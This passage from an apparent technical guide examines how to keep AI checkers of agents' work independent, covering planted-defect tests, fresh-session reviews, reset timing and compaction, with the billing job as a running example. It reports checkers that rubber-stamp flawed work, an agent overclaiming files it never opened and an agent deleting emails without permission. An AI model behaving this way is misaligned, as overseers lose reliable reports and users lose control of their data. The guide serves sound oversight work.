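The formula fails if the checkers have no findings in common, because *c* is then zero. *Context Engineering* (2026), which describes the method's use in software inspections, gives a corrected version that avoids this:

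*N* = (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1) ÷ (*c* + 1) − 1

In the billing example this gives 29.5.

Both versions need independent checkers. If some errors are easy for both checkers to find and others are hard for both, the overlap is larger than their catch rates alone would produce, and the estimate is too low. Suppose the billing code also contains ten errors that depend on the unit, which neither checker questions. The counts are still 20, 15 and 10 and the estimate is still 30, but the code contains 40 errors.

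Song's data can be used to test the formula because the true number of errors is known. A fresh session of the producer's own model caught 56 of the 150 planted errors, and GPT-5.4, from another developer, caught 64, with 35 in common. From these counts, the formula estimates about 102 errors in total. The two checkers found 85 between them, so a team relying on the estimate would expect about 17 more, but 65 remained. The underestimate is probably due in part to some errors being harder to catch than others. Averaged over all its runs, the producer's model caught 48% of factual errors but only 19% of the gaps in error recovery, and GPT-5.4, when it also had the original request, caught 58% and 34%. Applying the formula to each type of error separately would reduce the problem, but each estimate would be based on smaller counts.

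AI checkers may be especially prone to overlap in what they find and miss. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models tended to list the same limitations of a research paper, while human experts' lists differed from one another. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions about which publications belonged in a review. Seven relevant publications were each included by only one set, and in every case people had made that set. If the team had used only language models, comparing the sets would not have revealed that those seven were missing.

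False alarms raise the estimate instead. Two checkers seldom invent the same error, so unconfirmed findings increase *a* and *b* but not *c*. Once someone has removed these findings, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. An estimate of five remaining errors is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but errors may remain even when the estimate is zero.

### Removing old scores and author labels

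A harness can test whether a piece of context affects the checker's verdict by removing it. It copies the checker's session, deletes the earlier scores, the note "confirmed in review" or the author's name, and asks for the verdict again. As with a replayed exchange, the harness should run each version several times. If deleting earlier approvals changes many verdicts from approval to objection and few the other way, those approvals were probably biasing the checker toward approving.

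This test doesn't require known errors, so a team can use it at any stage of real work, but it can't show which verdict is right. It also removes only one influence. If the harness deletes "confirmed in review" at stage 8 of the billing job, the conversation still contains seven rounds of explanation that assume dollars.

If changing the label on a piece of work doesn't change a checker's judgment, the checker isn't necessarily independent. It may barely examine the work, so that a label can't do much to distort its judgment. Alharbi gave the two models each paper with no authors listed, with prestigious affiliations, or with obscure ones, and found no detectable effect on scores or on the detection of errors. But with an ordinary review prompt, the models missed 88% of the inserted errors.

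### Tests that the checker ran itself

The easiest figure to collect is the share of verdicts for which the checker ran a test or opened a source that could have shown the work to be wrong. In the billing job, comparing a migrated charge with an old invoice would count, but rereading the project notes wouldn't. Running the producer's stage 4 tests wouldn't count either, because they repeat the assumption about dollars. If the share drops from 80% to 20% while the approval rate stays at 97%, the team has a good reason to start planting defects.

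The count of files an agent has opened should come from the harness's log, not the agent's report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". The report was true, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules and missed two of the four planted defects. In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 24 of 519 files while planning a software team's next round of work, and missed all three planted defects.

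A citation doesn't prove that the checker verified a claim. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers had a language model review a table with deliberate errors. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted other wrong entries and cited page numbers as their source.

### Human reversals and errors found later

Quilt's blog recommends recording, for each size of work unit under review, how often a person overturns the checker's verdict when merging the work and how many defects escape. It says that nobody has published such figures. The essay on tianpan.co adds that the checker should not be able to tell which approvals a person will read. The person should also reach a verdict before seeing the checker's, to avoid being anchored by it.

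Small samples are a problem here too. If 8% of approvals are wrong, a person who checks 20 approvals without missing an error will find nothing wrong nearly one time in five. Even after 30 correct approvals in a row, the true error rate could be almost 10%. A ten-stage job has only ten approvals, so human sampling works better for judging a harness over many jobs than for catching a decline within one.

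A change of human reviewer can look like a change in the system. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed human ratings of 2,611 interviews that an AI agent conducted with job applicants over five months. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. Average scores levelled off when the stricter reviewer joined, but adjusting for the reviewers showed that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. The adjustment was possible because one reviewer scored every batch and the other also scored nine of them.

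The same design suits AI checkers. If the harness replaces the checker at stage 6, the old and new checkers should both review a few of the same artifacts, so that the team doesn't mistake a stricter checker for a worse producer. A checker can also change when its provider updates the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends versioned records that link each verdict to the configuration behind it, which would let a team rule out such a change.

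Errors found after approval are the most direct evidence of lost independence, because they are real mistakes that the producer made and the checker missed. But the team finds them too late to help the task in progress. In the billing job, the first sign may be a customer's complaint about an invoice for $4,999. The team can then trace the error back through the approvals, see what the checker had in its context each time, and add the error to the set it plants in later jobs.

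### Studies that follow a checker over time

No study found so far tracks one AI checker's catch rate through a long live task. Zhang and Esposito's study covers a long period, but its reviewers are people and it consists of many short interviews.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tracked an AI judge of generated images over five rounds of training. The researchers updated the judge after each round on its own labels. Its peak agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19, where 1 would mean both ranked the images identically. This shows that a checker can drift when it learns from its own verdicts, but the drift occurred in the model's weights, which normally stay fixed during a long task while only the context changes.

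*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) is closer in form and introduces MCR-Bench, a benchmark built from code reviews with several rounds. As newer changes and discussions came in, models often stopped tracking defects they had found early and developers had only partly fixed. A harness can check for this in live work by keeping its own list of objections and closing each one only when evidence settles it. At stage 8 of the billing job, the question about the unit would still be on that list.

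## Reviewing in a fresh session

The simplest way to restore a checker's independence is to restart it in a new session. The harness saves the artifact and gives the new session only that artifact and a request to review it, leaving out the earlier conversation. Any findings then go back to the producer for repair. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, puts such a review at about 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 50,000 for a typical session that produces the work.

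At stage 8 of the billing job, the new checker would see the invoice code but not the seven earlier approvals or the note "confirmed in review". It would still have to think to check the unit.

### An experiment with 150 planted errors

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The model then inserted five errors in each, namely a wrong fact, a contradiction, something unsuited to real use, something a reader could misunderstand and an omission. One date function, for example, counted Saturdays as business days. The same model then reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

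A program compared the findings with the planted errors. Precision is the share of findings that match a planted error, and recall is the checker's catch rate. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A checker that flags every line has perfect recall but a poor F1, because its precision is very low. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged the scores, so the last column of the table can't be calculated exactly from the two before it.

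| Condition | What the checker saw | Findings per artifact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One review in the producer's session | The whole conversation | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The original prompt and the artifact | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the producer's session | The whole conversation and the first review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

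In every condition, the checker missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

### What survived the correction

These figures come from the second version of the paper. The first version claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives, but that claim was based on only the first of the three runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run, then 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

In one run of the single same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced these descriptions, and so excluded the run. It had scored 19.4%, so excluding it raised that condition's average from 24.5% to 27.1%.

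With the run excluded and an adjustment for three comparisons, the fresh session still beats a second review in the producer's session (*p* = 0.004). Its lead over a single same-session review could easily be chance (*p* = 0.26), and its lead over the fresh session with the request falls just short of the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.057). Including the run would have made all three leads significant. The remaining records contain no raw model output either, and Song describes them as unverified.

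Even the result that survived is hard to interpret. In the later comparison of different models, Song published the prompt for the second same-session review, which instructed the checker to focus on parts it had not pointed out before. That review produced about as many findings as a single review, which suggests that the score counted only the findings listed in the second review. If so, a checker that followed the instruction lost credit for the errors it had already reported. The same-session reviews were also in Korean, while the fresh-session reviews were largely in English. The scoring program compared the wording of the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted what the fresh sessions found.

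The catch rates also depend on the scoring program. It could credit a finding for naming the right line even if the description was wrong, and it counted a real defect that nobody had planted as a false alarm. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) reports 52.9% recall and 37.6% F1 for a single fresh review of the same artifacts, using a revised program that handled Korean word endings better. Song attributes the increase to the scoring, not to better reviews. A reasonable reading is that the fresh checker caught between a quarter and a half of the errors.

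### Why the experiment says little about long tasks

Each artifact came from a fixed prompt, so the conversation missing from the fresh session was probably short. It included no rounds of explanation and approval like those in the billing job.

The model also planted the errors in separate sessions, after it had produced the artifacts, so the producer's conversation contained no reasoning that led to the errors and no defence of them. According to the published prompts, the same-session review pasted the altered artifact into a new user message. The experiments on self-attribution showed that models judge work more strictly in a user message than in their own turn, and that much of their leniency disappears when they didn't write the work. Song's same-session condition probably removed most of what makes self-review lenient, so its near tie with the fresh session isn't surprising.

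The experiment therefore neither establishes an advantage over self-review nor rules out a large one at stage 8 of a real job.

Song's result for the fresh session with the request seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' finding that stating the requirements reduces false alarms. In Song's test, the request made almost no difference, with 3.2 false alarms per artifact when the checker had it and 3.1 when it didn't. A checker can spot a wrong fact or a contradiction without knowing what the user asked for. But in the billing job, a charge of $4,999 is suspicious because customers' bills are required to stay the same, so Song's result is a poor reason to withhold that requirement from the checker.

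### Adding a second fresh review

A second fresh session can catch errors that the first one missed, but it can also add many false alarms. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, a second independent session raised recall from 52.9% to 62.0%, but it also raised false alarms per artifact from 5.2 to 9.7, and F1 dropped from 37.6% to 26.3%.

Song thinks checkers invent problems in later rounds because the easy errors are gone and they are under pressure to report something. This could explain what happens when a checker knows about an earlier review, but the second session here received only the artifact. A simpler explanation is that each session raises about five false alarms, so two raise about ten.

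Part of the drop in F1 also comes from the scoring, because when both sessions reported the same error, the repeat counted against precision. A harness can merge repeats, which would raise the precision of the combined list from 17% to 24%, though a single review scored the same way would have 34%. With repeats merged, the second review adds nine percentage points of recall and about 4.5 false alarms per artifact. That is worthwhile in the billing job, where false alarms do little harm, but not if every finding triggers a rewrite. Song ran this condition only once per artifact.

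Another variant gave the second session the first session's questions, with answers from a new session that played the author. Its F1 was 30.3%, not significantly different from that of the variant with questions alone. In one pilot case, three of the checker's four new findings criticised the answers instead of the artifact. Telling the checker to treat the answers as reference material reduced false alarms only slightly.

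### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Song's checkers could only comment on text. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes a harness at Anthropic in which the checker uses the software it is judging. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The producer, called the generator, builds the application. The checker, called the evaluator, opens the application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would and inspects the database. It then grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the work goes back to the producer with detailed feedback.

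The planner deliberately leaves out technical details, because a wrong detail in the specification would spread through everything that follows.

The checker was still too lenient after it was separated from the producer. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious paths through the application. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that a person would have disputed and rewrote its instructions to address them. Anthropic still recommends the separation, because making a separate checker sceptical proved much easier than making a producer critical of its own work.

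Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, describe a checker that has its own context and instructions. The team tried giving it the record of the producer's work but went back to a structured handover. The checker reports what is wrong with the output, and the producer finds the cause.

The checker in this harness is separate from the producer, but it doesn't start a fresh session for each review. An earlier Anthropic harness did reset its agents between sessions, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too soon as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, but a reset did, provided that a handover file carried enough information to the next session. Claude Opus 4.5 largely didn't do this, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran the agents continuously with compaction. Rajasekaran made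 that decision to keep the agents productive, and did not measure whether the checker became more lenient as its own earlier grades accumulated.

### Costs and results

Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent on the same model, Opus 4.5. Both received a one-sentence request for a program that lets people make retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but the characters in the game did not respond to the keyboard. The full harness took six hours and cost $200. Its game was playable, though one level had a wall the player couldn't get past.

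The checker reported specific bugs. For example, a tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the drag started and ended, and the delete key failed because the code required two values when a click set only one. The checker still missed bugs in features that took several steps to reach.

Each arrangement was run only once, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The harness also had a planner and more than 20 times the budget, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the checker.

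A later run gives a better idea of what checking itself costs. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the division into short stages and had the checker review the whole application after each round of building. The task was a music production program:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| Three rounds of building | 3 hours 20 minutes | $113.85 |
| Three rounds of checking | 25 minutes | $10.39 |

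Checking took 8% of the budget, but the second and third rounds of building, which followed the checker's reports, cost another $42.77. Checking and repair together came to 43% of the budget. In its first report, the checker praised the application but failed it because users couldn't move audio clips along the timeline and several instruments had no controls. In the second, it reported that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. A checker that only read the code or the producer's summary could easily have missed faults like these. The model also can't hear, so no brief could have enabled it to judge the music.

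Rajasekaran concludes that a checker is worth its cost when the model can't do the task reliably alone. Some work that had needed a checker no longer needed one with Opus 4.6.

### Agreeing the acceptance criteria with the producer

In the first version of the harness, the producer and the checker agreed on a "sprint contract" before each stage. The producer proposed what it would build and how to test it. The checker could object to weak tests, missing cases or an overly broad scope, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. The contract for the game program's level editor had 27 criteria.

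This gives up some managerial independence, to use the term from NASA's tradition, because the producer drafts the list of what the checker will examine. Suppose the contract for stage 2 of the billing job says that every migrated amount must equal the stored amount. A migrated value of 4999 matches a stored value of 4999, so the stage passes. A stricter checker would pass it too, because the mistake is in the criterion.

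The arrangement still has advantages. The agents fix the criteria before any code exists, so the producer can't adjust them to fit what it managed to build. Precise criteria also help counter the leniency that Rajasekaran saw, because a checker can dismiss a vague worry more easily than a specific failure, such as a delete key that doesn't work. Prabaker and Wilson say the harness regularly shows both agents the original specification, so the checker can refer to it as well as the contract.

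But agreeing on the contract also leads the checker to see the task as the producer does. Because the checker helped write the tests, it may be slow to notice that one is wrong. The evidence on verdicts under challenge also suggests that a checker may drop a good objection during the negotiation when the producer answers confidently. Neither account of the harness measures how often these problems occur.

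The contract probably makes the checker better at checking whether the software does what the agents agreed on, but worse at noticing when they agreed on the wrong thing. A harness could reduce the second problem by having a fresh session write its own tests from the user's request before it sees the producer's proposal. For stage 2, one such test might check that a migrated charge matches an old invoice. A session that took no part in the negotiation could also do the final grading. Both suggestions are untested.

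### The Claude Science reviewer

Anthropic also sells a product with a built-in checker called Claude Science, a workbench announced in June 2026 in which Claude searches databases, runs analyses and writes up results for scientists. According to Anthropic's *The reviewer*, the checker re-reads Claude's recent responses, the plan the user approved, the saved files and the record of what actually ran, then looks for claims that don't match. Typical findings are results that Claude reported without computing, numbers that contradict their source files, citations that don't support the claim and plan steps that Claude skipped.

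The checker runs after responses and at intervals during long work, and users can request a review at any time. Automatic review is on by default for the Max, Team and Enterprise plans. On the Pro plan, users have to switch it on for each session.

This checker deliberately reads the producer's account because that is what it is checking. It is less likely to absorb the producer's framing than a checker doing an open-ended review, because its question is narrow and can be answered from the execution record. If the producer in the billing job wrote "Tax calculation verified against invoices" without opening an invoice, the checker should catch that.

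The checker would be much less likely to catch the wrong unit. It does not rerun analyses or judge whether the method suits the research question, although it can object when a conclusion doesn't follow from the method. At stage 2, the code ran as reported and the report described it accurately. The record would support every claim except the assumption about dollars, and the checker could question that assumption only if the producer had stated it.

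Claude responds to each finding by correcting the work or explaining why the finding doesn't apply. The user can see the finding with its evidence, but if nobody looks, Claude, as the producer, makes the final decision. Users can add their own criteria but can't remove or weaken the built-in ones.

There is little public evidence on how well this works. For *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed scientists who had used the product. One said that early testers had asked for a button that made Claude review its own output sceptically, and that the button noticeably improved accuracy. Another found that the literature reviews still contained occasional mistakes, so his team had to check them carefully. These are impressions from a few users, and they don't show what share of errors the review catches.

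### What a fresh session removes and what it leaves

A fresh session removes the producer's explanations, the checker's earlier verdicts, and the position in the conversation that makes the work look like the checker's own. It doesn't change the checker's training, which Song's data suggest matters a great deal. Of the errors found by a fresh review, a same-session review, or both, about 60% were found by both. For two fresh reviews, the overlap was 52%. Song saw no clear sign that changing the session changed which errors the model found, though this may be partly because the conversations were short.

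Repeating the review doesn't solve this either. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026), a theoretical preprint, models the weakness shared by producer and checker as a blind spot. If a checker approves 99% of wrong answers, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 1.01. Further approvals add little when they all depend on the same blind spot. If each approval appears to multiply the odds by five, three would appear to multiply them by 125, but all three checkers may have made the same mistake, such as wrongly reading "amount_usd" as dollars. Brilliant expects a fresh context to remove only part of the blind spot.

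A reset also leaves the brief unchanged. Brilliant argues that a model given a neutral request and the usual instructions to be a helpful assistant will give balanced, diplomatic comments whatever the quality of the work. This is an untested prediction in the preprint, but it fits Rajasekaran's experience with a separate checker that had to be taught to fail work. A team can write a stricter brief and test it on both sound work and work with planted defects.

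## When to reset the checker and what to pass on

A reset removes the producer's framing, but it also removes information the checker needs. At stage 8 of the billing job, a new checker has no record that a local tax rule explains the rounding on invoices, or that the question about the unit is still open. Long conversations can make a checker less accurate, but each handover can lose information. The harness therefore needs rules for how often to reset the checker and what to give the new session.

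### How accuracy changes as the context grows

Strong checkers can stay accurate at moderate lengths. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested how well AI checkers chose the better of two responses in contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length. Kev-4B, a small model, was right 78% of the time at 4,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points at 8,000 and reached 44% at 64,000. The longest group had only 17 items, and Kev-4B could process nine of them, so the figures at that length are rough.

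Checkers tend to be less accurate on longer work, but only on some tasks. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested four strong checkers on six datasets. Accuracy generally fell with length on three of them, but on another it didn't fall, and some checkers did better on the longer texts.

Performance can decline much more in agents that act over many steps. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites research on web agents that succeeded on 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context. Most failures came from the agents losing track of the objective and repeating unproductive actions.

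Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, attributes such declines to the number of steps rather than context length. Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, did synthetic tasks such as tracking account balances. When Mittal shortened the context but kept the number of steps the same, success fell faster as tasks got longer. However, the shortened context left out some of the agent's earlier reasoning, so information lost in the handover may partly explain the result.

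Some newer models appear to lose little accuracy when they are reset. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, replaced an agent's conversation with a summary whenever it approached a limit, set between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Across six benchmarks of long tasks, accuracy changed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When they replaced the conversation after every action, accuracy on SWE-bench Verified went from 70.0% to 70.2% for Opus and from 84.4% to 82.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

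Conversation length alone is a fairly weak reason to reset a strong checker, at least up to 64,000 tokens. The better reason is that the conversation contains the producer's explanations and the checker's old verdicts.

### When a reset becomes worth its cost

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen model when an agent should hand over to a fresh one. They measure each step's unreliability by its log-loss, −ln(probability that the step is right). A log-loss of 0.02 means the step is right about 98% of the time. These probabilities multiply across the steps of a task, so the log-losses add.

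Their illustrative task is a ledger with one transaction per step. The task statement takes 1,000 tokens and each step adds 400. At a context length of *c* tokens, a step has a log-loss of 0.002 + 0.000005*c*. A single agent that keeps the whole conversation has 1,000 + 400*t* tokens at step *t*, so its log-loss is

0.002 + 0.000005(1,000 + 400*t*) = 0.007 + 0.002*t*

The alternative is to use a fresh agent for every step, which starts from the task statement and a 300-token summary. With the new transaction, its context is always 1,700 tokens long, and its log-loss is 0.0105. The handover adds 0.02, for a total of 0.0305. The first step needs no handover and has a log-loss of 0.009 in both arrangements.

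From step 12, each further step is less reliable for the single agent than for a fresh one. But the early handovers were a net cost, and the fresh agents need until step 22 to make up for it. Over a task of *L* steps, the totals are

single agent: 0.007*L* + 0.001*L*(*L* + 1)

fresh agent for every step: 0.009 + 0.0305(*L* − 1)

The table gives these totals and, in brackets, the chance that the whole task is right. The last column applies the same assumptions to a reset every five steps.

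| Steps in the task | Single agent | Fresh agent every step | Fresh agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.180 (84%) | 0.284 (75%) | 0.158 (85%) |
| 21 | 0.609 (54.4%) | 0.619 (53.8%) | 0.373 (69%) |
| 22 | 0.660 (51.7%) | 0.650 (52.2%) | 0.386 (68%) |
| 100 | 10.8 (0.002%) | 3.03 (5%) | 1.82 (16%) |

Resetting at every step incurs the handover loss too often. For a long task, the best interval between resets in this model is √(2 × handover loss ÷ growth in log-loss per step), which is √(0.04 ÷ 0.002), or about 4.5 steps. If accuracy didn't depend on context length, resetting would never be worthwhile.

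Anchan and Sen then tested the model on a harder ledger with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Some transactions reversed earlier ones that they identified only by number, so the agent needed details from previous steps. The researchers measured how errors grew with context and how much a handover cost, and used the two measurements to predict how often a task would succeed. According to the prediction, a reset every five steps would be better from a depth of 10 transactions. They ran both arrangements on 100 ledgers at each of three greater depths:

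| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Reset every five steps, predicted | Reset every five steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the result. The scores leave out percentage fees, because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong, but resetting also led to more correct final balances at all three depths. The test gives weaker evidence about when resetting becomes worthwhile, because the researchers ran nothing shorter than 20 transactions and their uncertainty range for the crossover was 6 to 27. They also settled the details of the analysis after finishing the runs, so the predictions weren't made fully in advance.

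On the ledger task, the single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% per step below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000, but the same model's arithmetic had held up in the padding pilot described earlier. Each ledger step depended on earlier ones, and the agent's own mistakes stayed in the context. A checker's conversation is more like the ledger task than the padding pilot.

These agents were producers, so applying the result to checkers is an inference. A checker may lose less in a handover because it can reread the request and the artifact. If the conversation lowers its effective recall, as the previous sections suggest it might, its misses will grow faster and a reset will be worthwhile sooner. But nobody has measured the handover loss or the drop in recall for a checker in a long task.

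### Compaction compared with a true reset

Compaction and a true reset both shorten the context, but compaction is a poor way to restore independence because the checker that has absorbed the producer's assumptions also writes the summary. At stage 8 of the billing job, the checker would probably repeat the producer's assumption that the amounts are in dollars.

A summary may also leave out instructions that the checker needs in order to notice an error. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.9, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex about 2.7.

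The paper also covers 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In the billing job, a summary could therefore lose the requirement to keep customers' bills the same, since that is partly an instruction about what to leave alone.

Such losses can cause direct harm. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. The summary left out that condition, and when the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

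Benchmark scores often don't show the problem. In Salle and colleagues' study, the agents' scores mostly held up because the files with their work were still on disk. Belcak and colleagues also put the original task into every new conversation, which may help explain why frequent compaction did so little damage. A harness can likewise give a checker the original request word for word instead of a summary of it.

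Compaction can also make weaker agents less efficient. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that among agents prone to stopping early, the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23% with compaction. Across the study, agents made 1.7 to 3.1 times as many calls with compaction as without it.

*Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on checkers. Seven models judged records of agents' work, first in full and then with an earlier part replaced by a marker. Of the verdicts that were correct on the full record, 20.3% became wrong or unusable after the replacement. The figure was 30.9% when the missing part was work that one agent had delegated to another. Checkers that had to identify the evidence for their verdicts more often declined to give a verdict, which is a safer failure than a wrong approval.

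Restoring the missing record recovered 79.8% of the verdicts lost to compaction. In a smaller test with two of the models, Sheshanarayana and Goli compared three ways of recovering lost verdicts:

| What the checker received | Share of lost verdicts recovered |
|---|---|
| The same shortened record again | 23–33% |
| The names of the missing actions and tools | 34–54% |
| The exact missing record | 74–83% |

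Asking again fixed some of the failures, so those were just instability. The rest of the pattern supports giving a fresh checker access to original records. But a marker contains less than a good summary would, so ordinary compaction may do less damage. The main measure also starts from correct verdicts, so it can't show how often removing part of the record would correct a mistaken one, which is what a reset is supposed to do in the billing job.

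### Every round, at stage boundaries or after a warning

*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises two common ways of timing compaction. Waiting until the context is nearly full leaves old and mistaken text in place for many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a subtask and erase information the agent still needs. Resetting a checker at the end of a stage avoids both problems. By then the checker has given its verdict, so the reset doesn't interrupt an investigation.

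The invented figures from the section on measurement show why timing could matter. There, the dependence between checker and producer rose by 0.1 with each stage. If a reset returns it to 0 and handovers cost nothing, the chance that all ten stages are right is:

| Reset schedule | All ten stages right |
|---|---|
| Before every new stage | 82% |
| Once, after stage 5 | 69% |
| Once, after a warning at stage 8 | 64% |
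| Never | 56% |

A warning from monitoring, such as a fall in the catch rate for planted defects, is the trigger that adds the least work if the harness already collects the data. But it comes late, because it takes many planted defects to distinguish a real decline from chance. A reset also doesn't correct approvals the old checker has already given. If the warning comes at stage 8 of the billing job, the new checker has to recheck the earlier stages, or the error at stage 2 will remain.

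At the other extreme, the harness can start a new checker every time the producer revises a stage. This prevents the long arguments in which a checker might give in. But each new checker has to read the work again and may raise different false alarms, so the producer could face a new list of objections in every round.

A reasonable default is to reset the checker at stage boundaries and keep the same one within a stage to confirm that the producer has fixed the problems the checker raised. If the producer disputes an objection, as it did at stage 2, a new session should decide. A warning would trigger an extra reset and a review of earlier approvals. No study found so far compares these schedules for checkers.

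### Evidence first, explanations later

Forensic examiners also need information that is relevant but can bias them. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually, but seeing it too early can influence which features the examiner notices in the print from the crime scene. Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which examiners receive information. As *Biased and Biasing* describes it, the examiner starts with the evidence, before learning about the suspect or a theory of the crime. The examiner then receives other relevant information, starting with the least biasing and most objective.

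The FBI's laboratory moved towards this kind of approach after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield and an official investigation found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. An expanded version of the procedure covers other kinds of experts. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert examines the questioned document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

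Forensic studies provide good evidence of the problem that the procedure addresses. Besides the fingerprint study mentioned earlier, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a study in which DNA analysts judged the same mixture differently if they knew a suspect had accepted a plea bargain. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. It also reports that knowing about an earlier decision can bias an examiner, which is close to the problem of a checker that sees old approvals.

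These studies show that context changes people's judgments, but they don't measure how much a better order improves accuracy. Applying that order to AI checkers is a further inference, though it fits the earlier experiments, in which explanations and old verdicts changed what AI checkers accepted.

The table applies the same order to the handover package, the set of materials that a fresh checker receives.

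| When | Material | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The task statement in the user's words | Move the billing code and keep customers' bills the same |
| At once | Acceptance criteria set before the work began | A migrated charge must match the old invoice |
| At once | The artifact at a fixed revision | The exact version of the code for reading old amounts |
| At once | Sources and tools | The old system's documentation, sample invoices and a way to run the code |
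| After the checker records its first verdict | The producer's explanation | The column is named "amount_usd" |
| After the checker records its first verdict | Earlier findings, with their evidence | Nothing in the change establishes the unit |
| Never | Old scores and approvals | "Confirmed in review" and the seven approvals |

If the checker reviews a fixed revision, everyone knows which version the verdict applies to, even if the producer keeps working. The harness should save the first verdict before it releases the explanation, so that any later change to the verdict is visible. Old scores stay out because they contain no facts about the artifact. Any useful reason behind them can go in with the earlier findings.

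A harness can probably keep the package's documentation and invoices in files rather than in the checker's context, provided that the checker is told they are there and opens them. Belcak and colleagues tested agents on seven benchmarks with long inputs, giving them either the whole input in the context or files they could open selectively. Accuracy with selective reading ranged from 0.4 percentage points lower to 40 points higher than with the whole input in the context.

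### Selective memory at Slack

Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a working system with some of these features. The company uses teams of agents to investigate security alerts. A Director agent plans the investigation, Expert agents collect evidence, and a Critic agent checks their findings. An investigation can involve hundreds of model calls, but no message history passes from one run of an agent to the next. The agents share three documents instead:

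- The Journal holds the Director's decisions, hypotheses and open questions.
- The Review holds the Critic's assessment of each finding, with a credibility score.
- The Timeline combines the credible findings into one account of what happened.

Slack's Critic receives a summary of the Experts' findings and can open the original queries and results to check whether they support each finding and whether the Expert used the right method. The Critic scored about 26% of 170,000 findings below the level that Slack calls plausible. Slack argues that passing on full histories could be undesirable even with unlimited context, because they might make agents less responsive to new information.

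The design passes on conclusions, however. Every agent reads the Journal, and in the published example the Director wrote "Preliminary assessment: false positive" before it sent a follow-up question to one of the Experts. That assessment was correct, so it did no harm there. The Critic also builds each Timeline from the previous one, including its scores, and removes findings that don't fit the wider account. In the billing job, it might remove the high invoice totals at stage 8 for that reason.

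Slack reports how the Critic's scores are distributed but not how often they are right. The example shows that a long investigation can run without full histories, but it doesn't show how independent the Critic is.

### Keeping track of settled and unresolved questions

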